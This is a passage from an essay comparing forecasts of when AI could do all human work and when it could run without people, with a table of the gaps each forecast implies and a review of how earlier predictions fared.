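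The 69-year gap between the answers makes little sense if one takes the questions literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them in every occupation. The gap must come largely from the wording. "Occupation" may have made respondents think of things a list of tasks leaves out, such as a patient's trust in a nurse. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

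AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some people for the year in which a milestone would have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The researchers then had to turn a few numbers from each person into a complete forecast and combine thousands of forecasts into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Even simple choices matter when people disagree this much. If three people answer 2030, 2040 and 2100, the middle answer is 2040 and the average is 2057.

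Both questions also ask when machines *could* do the work. Cotra's definition of self-sustaining AI requires that AI already have the factories and robots to do it, so even the 2116 date isn't a forecast of self-sustaining AI.

The answers also changed between surveys. The forecast date for AI to do every task had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to VentureBeat, so it moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd reports that they expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, slightly later than the 2050 implied by the 2023 survey. OpenAI published a proposed AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

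### The gap each forecast implies

For each forecaster, the table lists the forecast that comes closest to a date for general delegation, and a date for AI that no longer needs people. Subtracting one median from the other gives only a rough estimate of the time between them, because the same events could delay both.

| Forecaster | Start | End | Gap | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | mid-2027, AI passes the human level | 2030 at the earliest | about 3 years | Governments race to automate |
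| Cotra | about 2030, parity in AI research | more likely than not by 2036 | 6 years or less | Companies automate software and factories at the same time |
| Lee | by about 2036, possibly, AI has the mental abilities | about 2076 | about 40 years | Robot bodies are poor and spread slowly |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047, every task | 2116, every occupation | 69 years | Mostly the wording of the questions |
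| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028, all white-collar work | no date | none given | AI is already speeding up AI research |
| OpenAI | March 2028, automated researcher | no date | none given | A company goal |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | no date | no date | decades, or no end | Organisations change slowly and choose to keep control |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of milestone. In Cotra's forecast, the gap is about eight years if it starts at research adequacy and five if it starts at supremacy. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This is consistent with Lee's 50 years, because a superintelligent AI could still need people to keep its power stations running. In early September, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, but AGI is a different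 milestone from these.

The public's expectations also vary widely by milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. The question about jobs is closer to delegation, and the two groups are much further apart on it in relative terms.

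Some of the disagreement remains even when forecasts cover the same milestone. Cotra's and Lee's medians for it are about 40 years apart. Replacing Cotra's 2030 date for research parity with Lifland and colleagues' 2027 would lengthen her gap by only three years. The length of the gap therefore depends much more on robots and factories than on the date of automated research, which gets most of the attention.

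These dates could also change for political reasons. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, though they argue for slowing it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A limit on training new models would delay general delegation, but it might shorten the gap between general delegation and self-sustaining AI if robot factories kept growing in the meantime.

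### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

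Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance after defining the term precisely.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January 2026 she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least once, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. The latest figure is about 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, her first forecast was too low by nearly three months of progress and her revised one too high by nearly five. Both errors are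 small compared with the 40 years by which she and Lee disagree.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change in January 2026. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

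The AI 2027 scenario has held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the group raised this estimate to 70–90% in August. METR measured a speed-up in AI research that is five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People on his forecasting panel typically expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

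The usual mistake with robots has been to expect too much too soon. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that people tried to extrapolate from there to 99.99%. That required cutting errors by a factor of 100, and it was very hard to predict how long this would take. Lee gives only a few examples, and better AI may speed up progress in robotics. But if both kinds of mistake continue, general delegation will come sooner than most people expect and self-sustaining AI later, and the gap will be longer than *AI 2027* or Cotra's dates imply.
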